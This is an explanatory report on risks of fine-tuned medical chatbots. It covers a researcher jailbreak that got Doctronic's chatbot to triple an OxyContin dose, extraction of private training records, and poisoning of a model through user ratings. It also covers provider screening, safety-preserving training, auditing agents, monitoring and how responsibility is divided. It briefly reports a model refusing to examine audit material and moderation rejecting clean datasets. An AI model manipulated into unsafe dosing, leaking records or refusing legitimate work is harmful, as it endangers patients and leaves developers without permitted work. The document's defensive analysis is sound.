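In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for chronic conditions, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026) describes how Mindgard, a firm that tests AI systems for weaknesses, manipulated Doctronic's public chatbot into tripling a dose of OxyContin, an opioid painkiller. Neither account links the weakness to fine-tuning.

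Doctronic's Pavelle replied in an interview with MedCity News (2026) that the researchers had only got the chatbot to write unsafe text in a single session. The text authorised no prescription, and the Utah pilot doesn't allow the system to renew controlled drugs or change a treatment plan. This is a fair point about the pilot, because a false statement about OxyContin does less harm if no pharmacy will act on it. It is less reassuring about the public chatbot, because someone who already has the tablets doesn't need a prescription to act on the statement.

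### Drawing private records out of a fine-tuned model

An end user can also try to recover the contents of the developer's training file. If the pharmacy trained its model on old emails, the file contains patients' names, telephone numbers and illnesses.

When training examples follow a rule, such as passing questions about children's doses to a pharmacist, the model can lower its loss by learning the rule. But no rule predicts a patient's telephone number, so the model can lower its loss on the number only by storing at least part of it, which is called memorisation. To exploit this, an attacker gives the model the words that came before the number in the email and lets it continue.

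Membership inference has a more modest aim, which is to find out whether a particular record was in the training set. The attacker already has the text and compares how well the fine-tuned model and the base model predict each of its tokens:

Δᵢ = log p_tuned(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) − log p_base(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Δᵢ is positive where fine-tuning has made token xᵢ easier to predict. A record from the training file should have a higher average Δ than a similar record that was not in it, but the difference is small. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports one test in which the average was 0.393 for records in the training file and 0.331 for the others. A model trained on pharmacy emails gets better at predicting words such as "tablet" in any pharmacy email, and these large improvements make it hard to detect the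 traces of the particular records it was trained on.

Chen and colleagues reduced this noise by comparing the two models on many short runs of tokens and counting how many runs suggested that the record was in the training set. Across eleven datasets, a training record scored higher than an outside record 83.9% of the time on average, compared with 75.4% for the best earlier method and 50% for guessing. When they set the test to wrongly flag only 1% of outside records, it caught 14.6% of training records. That would still mislead someone searching for a few records among many. If 10 of 1,000 candidate emails were in the pharmacy's file, the test would flag one or two of them and about ten emails that weren't in the file.

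Membership alone can be damaging. If the chain trained a model only on emails about HIV medicines, proof that a man's email was in the file would reveal why he wrote. The attack, however, needs the probability of every token. Anyone with the model's weights can compute these probabilities, and some software for running models supplies them, but a chat window doesn't show them. A pharmacy customer who has only the chat window is therefore in a better position to try extraction than to test for membership.

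#### How much comes out

Results vary widely with the model and the data. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, planted 800 email addresses and telephone numbers in a training set, each between 1 and 50 times, and fine-tuned four models of one to two billion parameters. Their attacker knew the text just before each detail and saw only the model's answers. The attacker almost never recovered details that appeared once. When details appeared ten times, the attacker recovered 88.1% from Gemma-2-2B and 64.4% from LLaMA-3.2-1B, but almost none from Gemma-3-1B. At fifty appearances, the attacker recovered 61.7% from Gemma-3-1B.

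These figures are probably high for a pharmacy, because the researchers had explicitly trained the models to fill in missing private details. They also tried differential privacy, which limits each example's influence on training and adds random noise. With it, the attacker recovered nothing in 9,600 attempts, but the models became worse at ordinary tasks. On one test of reasoning about sentences, LLaMA's accuracy fell from 79% to 47%.

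Noor and colleagues also checked whether Chen and colleagues' method could predict which planted details would be extracted, and it did little better than chance. If a developer finds that outsiders can't tell which records were in the file, that therefore doesn't show that the records are safe from extraction, or vice versa.

The evidence closest to the pharmacy case comes from *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025). A team led from Yale fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to diagnose diseases from 10,000 real hospital records, deliberately leaving in the personal details. In 10,000 answers, the model reproduced 3,192 items of protected health information: 2,212 dates and ages, 901 names and 79 locations. The researchers also read 200 answers that overlapped with the records and found 98 sensitive items outside the standard definition of protected health information,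 including histories of drug and alcohol use, so removing names from the file would not have fully protected those patients.

The model copied more when the researchers gave it more of the record to start from. The share of its answers containing 30 consecutive tokens from the original rose from 2.3% when it was given the first 50 tokens to 28.2% when it was given the first 500. An attacker who already knows much of a record can therefore learn the rest more easily than a stranger can learn any of it. In the pharmacy's case, a former husband or a dismissed employee may be more dangerous than a skilled hacker. Stopping the training early would not have solved the problem, because in a related model memorisation rose sharply by the third or fourth pass over the data, while diagnoses kept improving until the seventh.

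Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, give reasons to be cautious about any simple rule. They trained models to write follow-up plans from 26,306 German hospital discharge summaries, a task for which the names in the summaries are irrelevant. The models memorised some names anyway. This matters to the pharmacy because its patients' names are in the questions, not in the answers it wants the chatbot to learn. How often a name appeared explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often the models reproduced it. This differs from Noor and colleagues' result, perhaps because the names played no part in the task.

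Fine-tuning didn't always increase the leakage either. When Szep and colleagues supplied the preceding text and the first character of each name, a small Llama model gave the right name 25 times before fine-tuning and 91 times after, though each count included only 15 different names. For a larger Llama model, the count fell from 83 to 48. The original models had presumably never seen these private records, so they probably guessed common names or worked names out from the text. A raw count of correct names therefore overstates how much a model has memorised.

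Counts of copied text can mislead in the same way. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) notes that much of what medical models copy is standard wording that reveals nothing about a particular patient. But doctors also copy passages from one note to the next, and 37.5% of the memorised passages that were revealing and specific to a patient recurred in several of that patient's notes. A regular customer who ends every email to the pharmacy with her full name and telephone number may face a similar risk.

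As with a doctored base model, the victims are the developer and the people in the data, including relatives and doctors whom the patients mention. But the developer also put the information into the file. The end user who receives it need not be an attacker. Someone who happens to begin a message with the same words as an old email could see a stranger's telephone number.

### End users whose chats and ratings become training data

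Pavelle also told MedCity News that the manipulated session had not changed how Doctronic's system works for anybody else. A developer can use that defence only if its model doesn't learn from its conversations. If the pharmacy chain adds its chat logs to the next training file, or trains on customers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, one customer can affect the answers all the others get.

The best-known warning is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter in March 2016. According to Harvard's *TayTweets with Trolls*, Tay used people's replies to refine its model of conversation. Hostile users soon got it to produce racist and sexist messages. Tay is weaker evidence of poisoning than its fame suggests, though. The Johns Hopkins News-Letter's *microsoft creates human like chatbot* (2016) reports that users could make it repeat any message by telling it to "repeat after me", and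 a chatbot that repeats an insult on request hasn't necessarily learned anything. Microsoft's Peter Lee admitted that the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this one.

#### Changing a model through ratings

Users of a modern chatbot have less control than Tay's users did, because they can rate its answers but not write them. A company might also expect thousands of honest ratings to outweigh a few bad ones. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one ordinary user could change a model under these restrictions.

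Their attacker asks questions in such a way that the model chooses more or less at random between a true statement and a false one, and then gives the false one a good rating. The developer later trains on the collected ratings. One of the training methods they used, KTO, minimises the average of

1 − σ(f·β·[r(x, y) − z₀]), where r(x, y) = log [p_θ(y | x) / p_ref(y | x)]

Here f is +1 for a good rating and −1 for a bad one, p_ref is the model before this training, z₀ measures how far the model as a whole has moved from its starting point, β sets the strength of the effect, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. After a good rating, training lowers this quantity by making the answer more probable. The formula has no term for whether the answer is true. The random choice matters because a user can't reward a false answer that the model never gives, and training can't raise the probability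 of an answer that it always gives.

The researchers simulated the ratings and trained Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model, usually on 2,000 examples, 10% of them supplied by the attacker. Before training, the model chose a false claim about an invented animal, the wag, in 5% of multiple-choice tests. After training, it chose the claim in 51%, or in 65% if the attacker had also included the question that later users would ask. With fake financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 80.7%. Scores on a general knowledge test stayed about the same, so the developer's usual checks would not have revealed the change.

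Adding honest ratings gave little protection. A hundred bad examples among 10,000 ordinary ones still produced a rate of 73% on the fake news. Souly and colleagues had likewise found that the number of planted documents mattered more than their share of the training data.

Multiple-choice tests, however, overstate how well the attack works. When the researchers asked open questions such as "What is a wag?", the model gave its original answers in nearly all set-ups. The rate of false answers reached 16% only when the attacker supplied half of 10,000 examples, which a single customer is unlikely to manage. Insecure code was the exception. With the standard 200 bad examples, the model wrote it in 60% of open-ended tasks, perhaps because it could already write such code and the training only had to make it do so more often. When the researchers used direct preference optimisation, another common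 training method, the false claims appeared in only 5% of open answers.

A pharmacy should worry most about errors that the base model already makes, as was the case with the insecure code. A customer who wants easier access to sleeping pills might notice that the chatbot sometimes leaves out the warning about dependence, and rate those answers highly each time. If the pharmacy chain retrains the chatbot every month on 2,000 ratings, one customer could supply 200 of them in a few evenings. At a company with millions of users, the same person would have to get past whatever filters the company applies, which Hillel and colleagues could not test.

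The customer would then be a data poisoner in the strict sense, like the bribed contractor, because the chain doesn't know that he is corrupting its data. He doesn't need the contractor's job, because the developer invites every visitor to contribute. Other customers can't easily correct him. *Constraining Participation* (2024), a study of ChatGPT's feedback buttons, found that the buttons' design discourages users from discussing or judging answers together.

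Most people who supply such data have no plan to manipulate the model. In Grosse and Ebert's survey, 53.8% of regular users did not know that companies could train models on their conversations, and 76.5% were unsure whether they could opt out. Honest ratings can also do damage. If customers with colds rate the chatbot highly for agreeing that they need antibiotics, training will make it more agreeable and less accurate. These customers contribute to the harm as much as the man who wants sleeping pills, but they are not attackers. The careless party is the chain, which chose to train on their approval.

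An end user can also be both a source of training data and an attacker. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, a survey by Wang and Luan (2026), cites research showing that poisoned data can make membership inference easier. In principle, an end user could therefore weaken a model by poisoning its training data and later use that weakness to learn about other people in the data.

### The end user as victim

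The woman who missed a tablet sees a chat window with the pharmacy's name on it. The window doesn't show which base model the pharmacy chain chose, what the chain trained it on, whether anyone tested the result, or whether the chatbot changed last night. Even knowing the base model's name might mislead her, because fine-tuning can remove the safeguards that earned the model its good reputation.

The patient does get advertising and, perhaps, a general warning. *Outrage of the Month* (Steinbrook, 2026) reports that Doctronic has told the public its chatbot is trained "exclusively on peer-reviewed medical sources". A patient cannot check this claim. Even if it is true, it covers only where the text came from, not whether the chatbot still refuses dangerous requests. A warning under the chat window that the chatbot can make mistakes is honest, but it applies equally to a well-tested model and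 a poisoned one.

How far she could have protected herself depends on the harm.

| Harm | What the end user could have done |
|---|---|
| The chatbot gives a dose that contradicts the packet | Read the packet or ask a pharmacist, if one is available |
| The chatbot recommends a useless supplement because somebody planted the advice | Very little, since the advice looks like any other |
| The chatbot answers a despairing question about an overdose directly | Almost nothing, since a person in crisis can't be expected to check |
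| Her old emails come out of the model | Nothing, since she wrote them before the chatbot existed |
| Her conversations enter the next training file | Opt out, if the chain told her and gave her the choice |
| She tricks the chatbot into approving a dangerous dose and takes it | Not do it |

### Whether end users accept the risk

A developer might answer that the woman accepted the risk and must bear the loss, because everybody knows that chatbots make mistakes and she chose to ask one about her medicine.

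The claim about knowledge is partly true. Most adults have heard that chatbots can be wrong, and she could reasonably expect an occasional error. But that is different from knowing that this chatbot lost its safeguards in training or that a contractor was paid to plant advice in it. Even the chain that runs the chatbot may not know these things, and she can't have accepted a danger the chain hadn't noticed, unless accepting a risk means accepting whatever happens.

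Her choice was real only if she had a reasonable alternative, such as a pharmacist at the counter or on the telephone. It was much less real at midnight, or if the chain had closed its advice line when it launched the chatbot. The chain also shaped her choice. Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* notes that an organisation decides where its chatbot appears, how prominently it is branded, which subjects it invites questions about and whether it expresses uncertainty. A pharmacy that puts its name on a chatbot and invites questions about medicines encourages people to rely on the answers.

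Even a free and informed choice to run a risk doesn't excuse everyone who made the risk worse. A patient who takes a drug accepts its known side effects, but not the risk that the factory put the wrong tablets in the box. Similarly, a customer might accept the errors that remain after careful training and testing, but not those that companies in the chain could have found in an afternoon. Companies seem to be losing this argument in practice, since PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that courts, regulators and insurers are making businesses pay for their chatbots' made-up answers.

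The argument also covers only people who used the product, and not third parties who accepted nothing, such as a child whose father follows the chatbot's advice on a dose.

Part of the argument still holds. Mondaq adds that offering a chatbot does not make it reasonable to rely on every answer. If the packet says one tablet a day and the chatbot says ten, an adult who takes ten without asking anybody is partly to blame, though less so if she is ill, frightened or unable to read the packet. The argument is strongest against somebody who spends an hour manipulating the chatbot into tripling a dose of painkillers and then takes them. He knew he was defeating a safeguard and could have stopped at any point, so the chain could fairly say that he chose the danger himself. If he gives the tablets to a friend, the friend has not chosen that danger.

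## What providers, developers and end users can each detect and prevent

End users can do little about a badly trained chatbot, so most of the protection has to come from the companies behind it. These companies know different things at each stage of a fine-tuning job. When a pharmacy chain fine-tunes a chatbot, the provider can see the account, the training file and the finished model, but doesn't know whether an answer about blood-pressure tablets is right. The chain knows what the answers should be and who wrote them, but can't tell what the base model learned before the chain bought access to it.

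### Sign-up

At sign-up, the provider learns little more than a name and a means of payment. An identity check doesn't reveal what a customer intends to do, but it may deter some fraudsters, and it gives the police somebody to look for afterwards.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* (2026), which cover its Tinker service, forbid customers to hide their identity or sell their keys without permission. They also require accurate account details but describe no procedure for checking them. Google is stricter about some of the most powerful models it hosts for other companies. Someone with authority to bind the customer's organisation must first accept a safety addendum, and Google runs some security work with Claude models through a verification programme set up by Anthropic. These rules cover the use of models rather than fine-tuning, but a provider could sort its fine-tuning customers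 by risk in the same way.

The tightest limits on who can start fine-tuning come from providers retiring old products. OpenAI no longer accepts new fine-tuning customers, and Microsoft gave developers until March 31, 2026 to start fine-tuning GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini.

### The training file

The provider can examine all of a developer's uploaded file before training. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes an automatic scan for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If the scan finds content above a set severity level, the job fails. The developer learns which categories caused the failure and pays nothing. Developers can't change the severity levels.

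*Announcing Fine Tuning for GPT-4, AI Studio Support, and API improvements* (AliciaFrame, 2024) gives two reasons for Microsoft's checks. Customers were worried about accidentally removing a model's safeguards, and Microsoft wanted to stop bad actors from deliberately adapting powerful models.

The four categories fit a pharmacy's problems poorly. They don't cover praise for a worthless slimming pill or a polite message asking a patient to pay for medicines that will never arrive. They presumably don't cover a patient's name and telephone number either.

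OpenAI also checks training files and rejects those it considers unsafe. Google's guide to tuning its Gemini models treats evaluation after training as optional, and describes neither a scan of the file for harmful content nor a safety test of the tuned model. Google may still run such checks without saying so. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* requires customers who use Anthropic's models to follow Anthropic's usage policy, but this doesn't establish whether anyone examines the training data.

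Thinking Machines Lab reserves a "right (but not the obligation)" to monitor what customers do and upload. It lists OpenAI's Moderation API, which classifies harmful text, among its subcontractors, so it apparently runs some customer material through the API. The terms don't specify which material or how often. A developer on Tinker therefore can't assume anyone has looked at its file.

### Changes to the training itself

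A provider that runs the training can also change the procedure to protect the model's refusals. Researchers have proposed many methods, which *GradShield* (2026) groups by when they act. Some change the training itself, and others repair the model's parameters afterwards.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, tested a method they call safety-preserving fine-tuning. At every step of training, the provider's machines compute two gradients, which are lists of numbers describing how a change in each parameter would affect the loss. The first, gᵤ, comes from the customer's examples. The second, gₛ, comes from a single example in which the model refuses a harmful request. An ordinary training step changes the loss on that refusal, Lₛ, by approximately

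Lₛ(θ − ηgᵤ) − Lₛ(θ) ≈ −η⟨gₛ, gᵤ⟩

where ⟨gₛ, gᵤ⟩ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. If this sum is negative, the step raises the loss on the refusal and so makes the model less likely to refuse. The method then removes the part of the customer's gradient that conflicts with refusing:

G = Gᵤ − UUᵀGᵤ

Gᵤ is the customer's gradient arranged as a matrix, and the columns of U are the main directions of the safety gradient. If the sum is zero or positive, the step goes ahead unchanged. Zhang and colleagues found that about ten directions captured most of the safety gradient, whereas learning mathematics or programming involved many more. Removing those ten therefore leaves many directions in which the model can learn the customer's task.

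The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after five passes over each training file. Task scores are out of 100.

| Training data | Harmful requests answered before training | After ordinary training | After safety-preserving training | Task score, ordinary | Task score, safety-preserving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 1.5% | 95.5% | 1.9% | – | – |
| Mathematics | 1.5% | 7.6% | 0.0% | 84.9 | 84.7 |
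| Database programming | 1.5% | 28.5% | 0.0% | 98.3 | 98.0 |

The method reduces measured usefulness very slightly. It also needs more computation, an increase that Zhang and colleagues call marginal. By their formula, the increase is about 16% with 64 examples per step and ten directions.

These scores don't measure whether a model has begun to refuse harmless questions. A pharmacy chatbot that declined every question about maximum doses would be useless, but it would look perfectly safe in the table. The method also can't be relied on to make up for weak safety in the original model. Mistral-7B answered 23.6% of harmful requests before any training and 24.0% after safety-preserving training on the harmful file. The method wouldn't do much to stop a model from recommending the slimming pill either, since a model can recommend a product and still refuse to help a forger.

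Many earlier defences weaken as training goes on. With DeepAlign, for example, the Llama model answered 4.6% of harmful requests after five passes over the harmful file but 26.4% after twenty. *Safety Anchor* (2026) reports that some defences had failed by the fifth pass, while its own method lasted for fifty. A provider that relies on a defence that weakens with training should limit how many passes a customer can choose.

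Providers can also protect a model before customers fine-tune it. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) describes a defence in which the provider slightly disturbs the model during safety training so that its refusals better withstand later changes. The provider doesn't have to read the customer's file or alter the customer's job. However, the defence may make the model worse at its tasks. Zhang and colleagues report that Vaccine, an earlier method of this kind, had this effect.

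A provider has less control when the customer writes the training program, as on Tinker, and no control when a developer trains an open-weight model on their own hardware. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), developers can train Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling model on Tinker or on their own hardware.

### Tests before release

When training ends, the provider can test the new model before the developer deploys it. Microsoft simulates a conversation with the model and checks the answers for the same four kinds of harm. If too many answers are harmful, the developer can't deploy the model and doesn't pay for the training. When a developer pauses a job, Microsoft also evaluates the intermediate version for safety before making it available.

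OpenAI tests fine-tuned models in 13 categories and blocks any model that fails too often in one of them. The categories include instructions for self-harm and advice on committing illegal acts, so the test might well catch a pharmacy chatbot that had become willing to explain how to overdose or forge a prescription. The test wouldn't show whether the chatbot's advice about insulin was correct. OpenAI also tells developers to run their own evaluations.

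In published tests, researchers have repeatedly got harmful fine-tuning jobs past providers' screening. Passing the screening is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe, and a provider that screens jobs but doesn't monitor how customers use the resulting models will miss some of the attackers who matter most. Screening is still worth having because it stops crude attempts and many accidents.

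Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, tried a more thorough inspection. They gave an AI agent the training file, the base model and the fine-tuned model, and asked it to score the job's risk from 0 to 10. The agent audited eight models trained with published attacks and five trained on ordinary data, 20 times each. It ran on Claude Sonnet 4, partly because the safeguards on a stronger model, Claude Opus 4, made it refuse to examine some of the material.

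The agent did best when it could combine several kinds of evidence. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the audits of ordinary models, it caught 56.2% of the attacks with all the tools, 23.1% when it could only read the training file, 19.4% when it could only run a standard safety test, and 1.4% when it could only ask the two models its own questions. More tools didn't always help, though, and one combination caught just 4.2%. The 1% rate is uncertain because it amounts to a single false alarm in 100 audits.

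Even a 1% false alarm rate would be a burden at scale. Suppose a provider runs 100,000 jobs a year and one in 1,000 is malicious. At the rates above, the agent would catch about 56 of the 100 malicious jobs and flag about 999 honest ones. Roughly 95% of the flagged jobs would be innocent, so the provider could not fairly close an account because of a flag alone. Some of these false alarms would still be useful to honest customers, such as a pharmacy. Egler and colleagues found that the agent sometimes flagged an ordinary model for a weakness that its training had accidentally caused.

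### Daily use

After release, the provider can monitor the questions and answers for as long as the model stays on its machines. When Microsoft sells a model directly, as it does with OpenAI's, it filters both in real time, for fine-tuned models as well as base models. The filter is separate from the model, so the customer's training doesn't weaken it. If the pharmacy's chatbot began giving despairing customers direct answers about overdoses, the filter might still block those answers.

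Other models on Microsoft's platform may have less protection. According to Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog*, screening covers these hosted models only if content filtering is switched on. Customers can't download the hosted models after fine-tuning them, so Microsoft can still cut off access. A developer who downloads a model from the catalogue becomes responsible for how it handles data.

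Filters check one exchange at a time, but a fraud may be recognisable only from hundreds of similar messages. Microsoft therefore also looks for recurring signs of abuse in each customer's traffic. When it finds them, other AI models review a sample of the questions and answers, and Microsoft employees may read them too. Google's automated classifiers scan for suspicious activity across its AI services. If they find any, Google may keep the customer's prompts for up to 90 days, let employees read them, ask the customer for an explanation and suspend the account.

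Thinking Machines Lab's terms let developers download many of the models they have fine-tuned on Tinker. Once a model is downloaded, only the developer can filter its answers. In any case, OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that developers moderate outputs and involve human reviewers, and OpenAI offers its own moderation tool for free.

### After an incident

The developer is usually the first to hear when somebody gets hurt. Microsoft has a web page and an e-mail address for reporting abuse, and Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) gives a contact for incidents, but an end user who doesn't know whose model the pharmacy uses can't tell which provider to contact.

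The provider can suspend the account or disable the model, but it may struggle to work out what went wrong. Microsoft keeps no record of its safety evaluations except whether the model could be deployed, and its customers can delete their uploaded files and fine-tuned models at any time. The pharmacy may therefore hold the only copy of the file that caused the problem, and a malicious developer would have a strong reason to destroy it.

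### What the developer can check

The honest pharmacy chain's most useful step is to record where each training example came from, who approved it and when. If the contractor turns out to have taken a bribe, the chain can remove all his examples and retrain the model instead of rereading the entire file. It can also compute a digital fingerprint of the approved file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents, and compare it with the fingerprint of the file it uploads. This would expose any changes a thief made after the pharmacist approved the examples.

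Such records can't go back further than the base model. Axios reports that Thinking Machines Lab used text from other open models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, in the final phase of Inkling's training. A pharmacy that builds on Inkling can't check that text. It can, however, get the model from a trustworthy source and keep patients' details out of its own file, so that a doctored model could leak little. Microsoft scans the software packages of the models it sells for flaws that could leak data, but it doesn't scan every model in its catalogue. Such a scan could also miss tampering in the model's parameters.

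The chain should also put the same questions to the base model and the fine-tuned model. These should include harmful requests and questions that could reveal changes a provider wouldn't think to check for. If the fine-tuned model named a particular supplement in 20 of 100 answers about poor sleep and the base model never mentioned it, the chain would have good reason to look into the contractor's work. A backdoor would probably escape this comparison too.

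A developer needs its own tools for such comparisons. OpenAI's fine-tuning customers could have used its evaluation tools, but OpenAI scheduled those to shut down on November 30, 2026, and recommends a product called Promptfoo instead.

The chain can also limit what customers add to the training data. Microsoft offers a feature that stores a chatbot's questions and answers so that developers can build training files from them, which lets end users influence the next version of the model. If the chain accepted only five ratings a month from each customer, someone who wanted to supply 200 in a month would need 40 accounts. The limit should be a number rather than a percentage, because experiments suggest that the number of bad examples matters more than their share of the data.

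A stolen key is less dangerous if it can only be used to ask the chatbot questions, not to start training jobs. The chain can also have its provider's system alert a member of staff whenever a job starts. The chain's staff can easily spot a job that nobody there ordered, which would look like any other job to the provider.

Finally, the chain must be able to find a bad version and withdraw it. If the log records which version gave each answer, the chain can trace and warn customers who received dangerous advice, though only those who gave their names. It should keep the last version that worked and practise switching back to it. OpenAI saves the versions from the last three passes of each job, but these all come from the same training file and may share the fault. If no version is safe, the chain can switch off the chatbot and send customers to a pharmacist. Google advises human supervision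 wherever a model could seriously affect people's rights. A pharmacist who already reads some of the answers will notice a fault sooner.

### What is left to the end user

The woman who missed a tablet can read the packet or ask a pharmacist, and she can leave out personal details the chatbot doesn't need. If something seems wrong, she can save the conversation and complain to the chain, and her complaint may be the first sign of planted advice. But one customer sees only her own conversation, so she can't know that the chatbot is recommending the same supplement to everybody.

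### Checks that depend on honesty

Most of the pharmacy chain's checks work only because it wants to find mistakes. Reading the contractor's examples helps against poisoning, and comparing the two models helps against accidents. Neither protects against management planting the advice itself. Management could even show its provider flawless records of who wrote each example.

That leaves only the provider to act before the product reaches the public. The provider can't rely on the customer's assurance that the data are clean, because a dishonest customer will give the same assurance.

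The table shows how far the main controls help in each case. "Poisoned data" includes examples from contractors and ratings from end users.

| Control | Malicious developer | Accidental weakening | Poisoned data | Tampered base model | End user who exploits the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check by the provider | Deters some and helps to trace others | None | None | None | None |
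| Provider's scan of the file | Stops openly harmful files | Little, if the file is harmless | Stops openly harmful examples | None | None |
| Safety-preserving training | Protects refusals, but does little against biased advice | Strong in tests | Protects refusals, but does little against biased advice | Uncertain | Leaves fewer weaknesses to exploit |
| Provider's test before release | Catches an obvious loss of refusals | Often useful | Likely to miss a backdoor or praise for a product | Likely to miss it | Keeps some weakened models off the market |
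| Filters and monitoring in use | Useful while the provider hosts the model | Block some harmful answers | Likely to miss praise for a product | Little | Block some harmful answers |
| Developer's records and reading of the data | None | Some | Strong if a person can recognise the bad examples | None | None |
| Developer's comparison with the base model | None | Strong | Good for planted advice, poor for backdoors | Poor, because both models share the fault | Reveals weaknesses to repair |
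| Limits on ratings and logs that enter training | None | Some | Strong against a single end user | None | None |
| End user's own checking | Helps if the lie contradicts the packet | Same | Same | Little | None |

### What the controls cost

Screening sometimes stops honest developers. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer complained in October 2025 that OpenAI had rejected a clean dataset as unsafe. OpenAI had accepted the same data for fine-tuning GPT-3.5, and its own moderation tool had flagged none of it, even on a very strict setting. A developer in *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected* described the same problem. Another, in *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, had to cut a file from 120 lines to 15 before OpenAI accepted it.

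These complaints come from people whose jobs failed, so they don't show how often this happens, and some of the files may have contained real problems. But a pharmacy could easily have the same problem. Its legitimate examples may mention overdoses, suicide and contraception. If it follows the advice to add refusals to its training file, it has to include the harmful requests that the chatbot should refuse, and a scan might flag those.

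Precise explanations of rejections would help developers correct their files, but they would also help attackers improve their next attempt. Microsoft names the category but not the offending example, which is a reasonable compromise for a file of 500 lines but would be little help with a file of 50,000.

Controls also take time. If a job fails the test after training, the developer has to start again and loses those hours, though Microsoft doesn't charge for the failed attempt. The delay could be dangerous if the pharmacy is trying to correct a wrong dose, because the corrected model has to pass the same checks as any other. The chain should therefore withdraw the faulty version without waiting for its replacement. Reviewing false alarms also takes up the provider's staff time.

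The loss of confidentiality is the hardest drawback to reduce, because a provider can't scan a file without processing its contents. Microsoft runs its evaluations in private workspaces, stores no training data in connection with them, and doesn't make customers' data available to OpenAI. Thinking Machines Lab avoids part of the problem by forbidding customers to upload health information, so the pharmacy could not use its patients' old emails there.

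Monitoring in daily use is more intrusive, since a Microsoft employee might read a patient's question about an HIV medicine after the system flagged it. Microsoft therefore lets customers apply to have their questions neither stored for monitoring nor reviewed by people, though automated review may continue. Under its general monitoring rules, Google by default does not log prompts from customers with a master agreement, a separate contract for its cloud services. A pharmacy chain has good reason to want such an exemption, but if its management is selling the slimming pill, the exemption removes some of the evidence that might have exposed the fraud.

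## Principles for dividing responsibility

"Responsibility" can mean several things, and different parties can be responsible in different senses. Blame is a judgment that somebody acted badly. A duty to prevent is an obligation to act before harm occurs, and a duty to compensate is an obligation to pay for it afterwards. If a contractor takes a bribe to plant praise for a herbal supplement in the pharmacy chain's training file, the contractor is to blame for what follows, but the chain may still have to compensate a customer who takes the supplement and falls ill.

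Blame, the duty to prevent harm, and the obligation to pay for it can fall on different parties. The contractor and the supplement maker deserve most of the blame. The chain had a duty to prevent the harm, because its pharmacist could have read the contractor's work. The customer will probably seek compensation from the chain, because the contractor has little money, and the chain can then try to recover what it paid from him.

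Compensation does not have to depend on blame. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, points to the American fund for vaccine injuries, which is funded by a tax on every dose. Roughly 60% of its awards come through settlements in which the government does not find that the vaccine caused the injury. A similar fund for chatbots could pay an injured patient without first resolving a dispute between the contractor, the chain and the provider. But a company that paid the same tax however it behaved would have little reason to take care, so Hilbert treats such funds as a complement to liability for fault.

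### Responsibility follows intent

Hilbert starts from the fact that a machine learning system can't learn anything until somebody chooses a goal for it, such as the loss that training lowers. Other people then choose the training data, the product, its safeguards and the questions put to it. Each choice expresses an intention, and investigators can trace it to a person or company. People are responsible for what they intend, and more so the more specific the intention. Responsibility should therefore depend on how closely each party's intention matched the harm, on the criminal-law scale that runs from purpose through knowledge and recklessness down to negligence.

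This principle allows for unpredictable models. The maker of a die chooses the result only if the die can land just one way; otherwise, the maker sets the odds. Hilbert compares a language model to a die with an enormous number of sides. Its makers don't pick any particular answer, but they shape the odds and are responsible for the dangers they knew or should have known those odds created. A customer who removes a model's safeguards changes the odds, and so takes over part of the maker's liability.

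The principle works well for a pharmacy chain whose management trains its chatbot to push a worthless slimming pill. It works less well for a chain that was careless but intended no harm. Nobody can judge whether that chain took enough care without knowing how much care it owed, which its intentions don't reveal. Asking what the chain should have foreseen doesn't help much either. *Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on accidents involving AI agents, accepts that foreseeability helps to establish a duty of care, but argues that it doesn't settle how to divide fault among several parties. In this case, both the chain and its provider could foresee by December 2026 that fine-tuning might weaken refusals.

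Hilbert concedes that each company's share of responsibility is hard to prove when one supplies the data, another trains the base model, a third fine-tunes it and a fourth deploys it. One remedy he considers comes from American pollution law, under which every contributor owes a share of the clean-up costs and has the burden of proving that it owes less.

### Responsibility follows control

Dries Buytaert, founder of the web-publishing software Drupal, defends a different principle in the essay *Responsibility follows control* (2026). He argues that whether an AI system does harm depends on a series of decisions by different people, and that it is fair to hold people accountable only for decisions they could have made differently. Model makers should therefore answer for testing and release; sites that distribute models, for the origin and integrity of the files; product builders, for what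 the system can reach and when a person must approve its actions; and users, for deliberate misuse.

On this view, several parties can be responsible for the same accident. Buytaert compares this to drink-driving. The driver is responsible for driving drunk, but the bar controlled whether to serve the last drink, and in many American states the victim can also sue the bar if it served a customer who was visibly intoxicated.

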